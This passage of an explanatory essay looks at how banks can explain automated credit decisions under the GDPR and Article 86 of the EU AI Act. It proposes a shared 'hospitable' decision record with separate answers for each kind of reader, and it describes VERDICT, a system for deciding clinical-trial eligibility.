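The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply when a person makes the final decision, as IBM's loan officer does. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A lender that buys scores can't avoid the rule simply by having an employee sign the refusal.

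Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more of the decisions that people help make. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

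According to DATUREX's copy of the article, EU or national law can create exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the page predates the July 2026 amendment, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. A lender should therefore check how the amendment affects this right.

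To explain the system's role in a credit decision, a bank has to describe how its staff use the score. A loan officer might accept every score, overrule one in ten, or look at the score only after reaching her own view. The network could produce the same score in all three cases, so a causal model of the network can't distinguish them. The bank would need a record of its procedure and of what the officer did in this case.

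BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is an advocacy group, and the text of the right mentions the system's role and the main elements of the decision but not a challenge. The standard is still sensible, because an applicant who learns only that "the AI system assisted our staff" has little to dispute.

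### A record with several answers

A bank could keep one record of the decision and answer each question from it. *Explanation for Whom?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls a record "hospitable" if it gives each of several legitimate questions its own marked answer, all drawn from the same decision. Such a record also keeps the differences between the answers visible instead of combining them into one verdict. The paper criticizes common measures of explanations, such as faithfulness and stability, for describing how an explanation relates to the model but not to the reader's question.

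For the applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly, such a record might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: did the formula run correctly? | Yes, it gave −0.4 for the data entered | Formula and inputs |
| Applicant: what would have changed the result? | An income of 48 or credit use of 50% | Formula and inputs |
| Applicant: were my data right? | No, her income was 50 | Payslip |
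| Loan officer: did anyone review the score? | An officer accepted it unchanged | Bank's procedure and log |
| Auditor: does the bank wrongly refuse more women? | Unknown, because the bank does not record sex | Data on applicants and repayment |

The developer is right that the formula worked, and the applicant has shown that the result was still wrong. If the bank summarised the record as "decision valid" or "decision invalid", a reader would miss either the faulty input or the working formula. The auditor's question also stays in the record, even though nobody can answer it yet.

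With a single causal model, people can answer questions that nobody thought of when the bank made the decision, such as whether an income of 45 and credit use of 52 per cent would have been enough. (They would, with a score of 0.17.) People can't do this with the table unless the record also includes the formula. But the record can include the payslip and the officer's review, which aren't part of the formula. The causal model therefore works best as one entry in the record.

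Separate explanations can suit their readers better than a shared one. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) argues that designers need more than a toolbox of techniques and should think through the whole process of explanation, starting with its intention. A bank could follow that advice and still repeat the problem in IBM's tutorial, where each reader gets a clear explanation but the explanations describe different models. The mismatch would be easy to spot in a shared record if every answer had to name the model and the decision it came from.

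The hospitable record also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a lender might leave out the awkward ones. Some readers can't see every answer, because the record may contain trade secrets or other people's data. Putting the answers side by side doesn't make them true. If the model were a large network, the answer about how it works could describe only one of many circuits that pass the same tests.

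The record also has to contain enough to support a challenge. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. It distinguishes between explaining how a decision arose and justifying why it should stand, and a sufficient record needs material for both. The paper adds that such a record doesn't by itself give anyone a right or a procedure to contest the decision.

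Software can produce some of these answers together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Language models first turn the trial's requirements and the patient's records into formal statements and mark each criterion as observed, filled in by assumption, or unresolved. Logical solvers then derive the decision, the steps that led to it, the assumptions it depends on, and the conditions that would reverse it.

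A doctor can therefore see how VERDICT reached a decision, override an assumption and run it again, or learn which missing test result could make a patient eligible. Because the solvers use one set of formal statements, their answers fit together, unlike the explanations in IBM's tutorial. But the solvers can't detect a mistake a language model made when reading the patient's file. The decision could follow from the formal statements and still be wrong about the patient, just as the bank's formula gave the correct result for an income entered as 40 that should have been 50.
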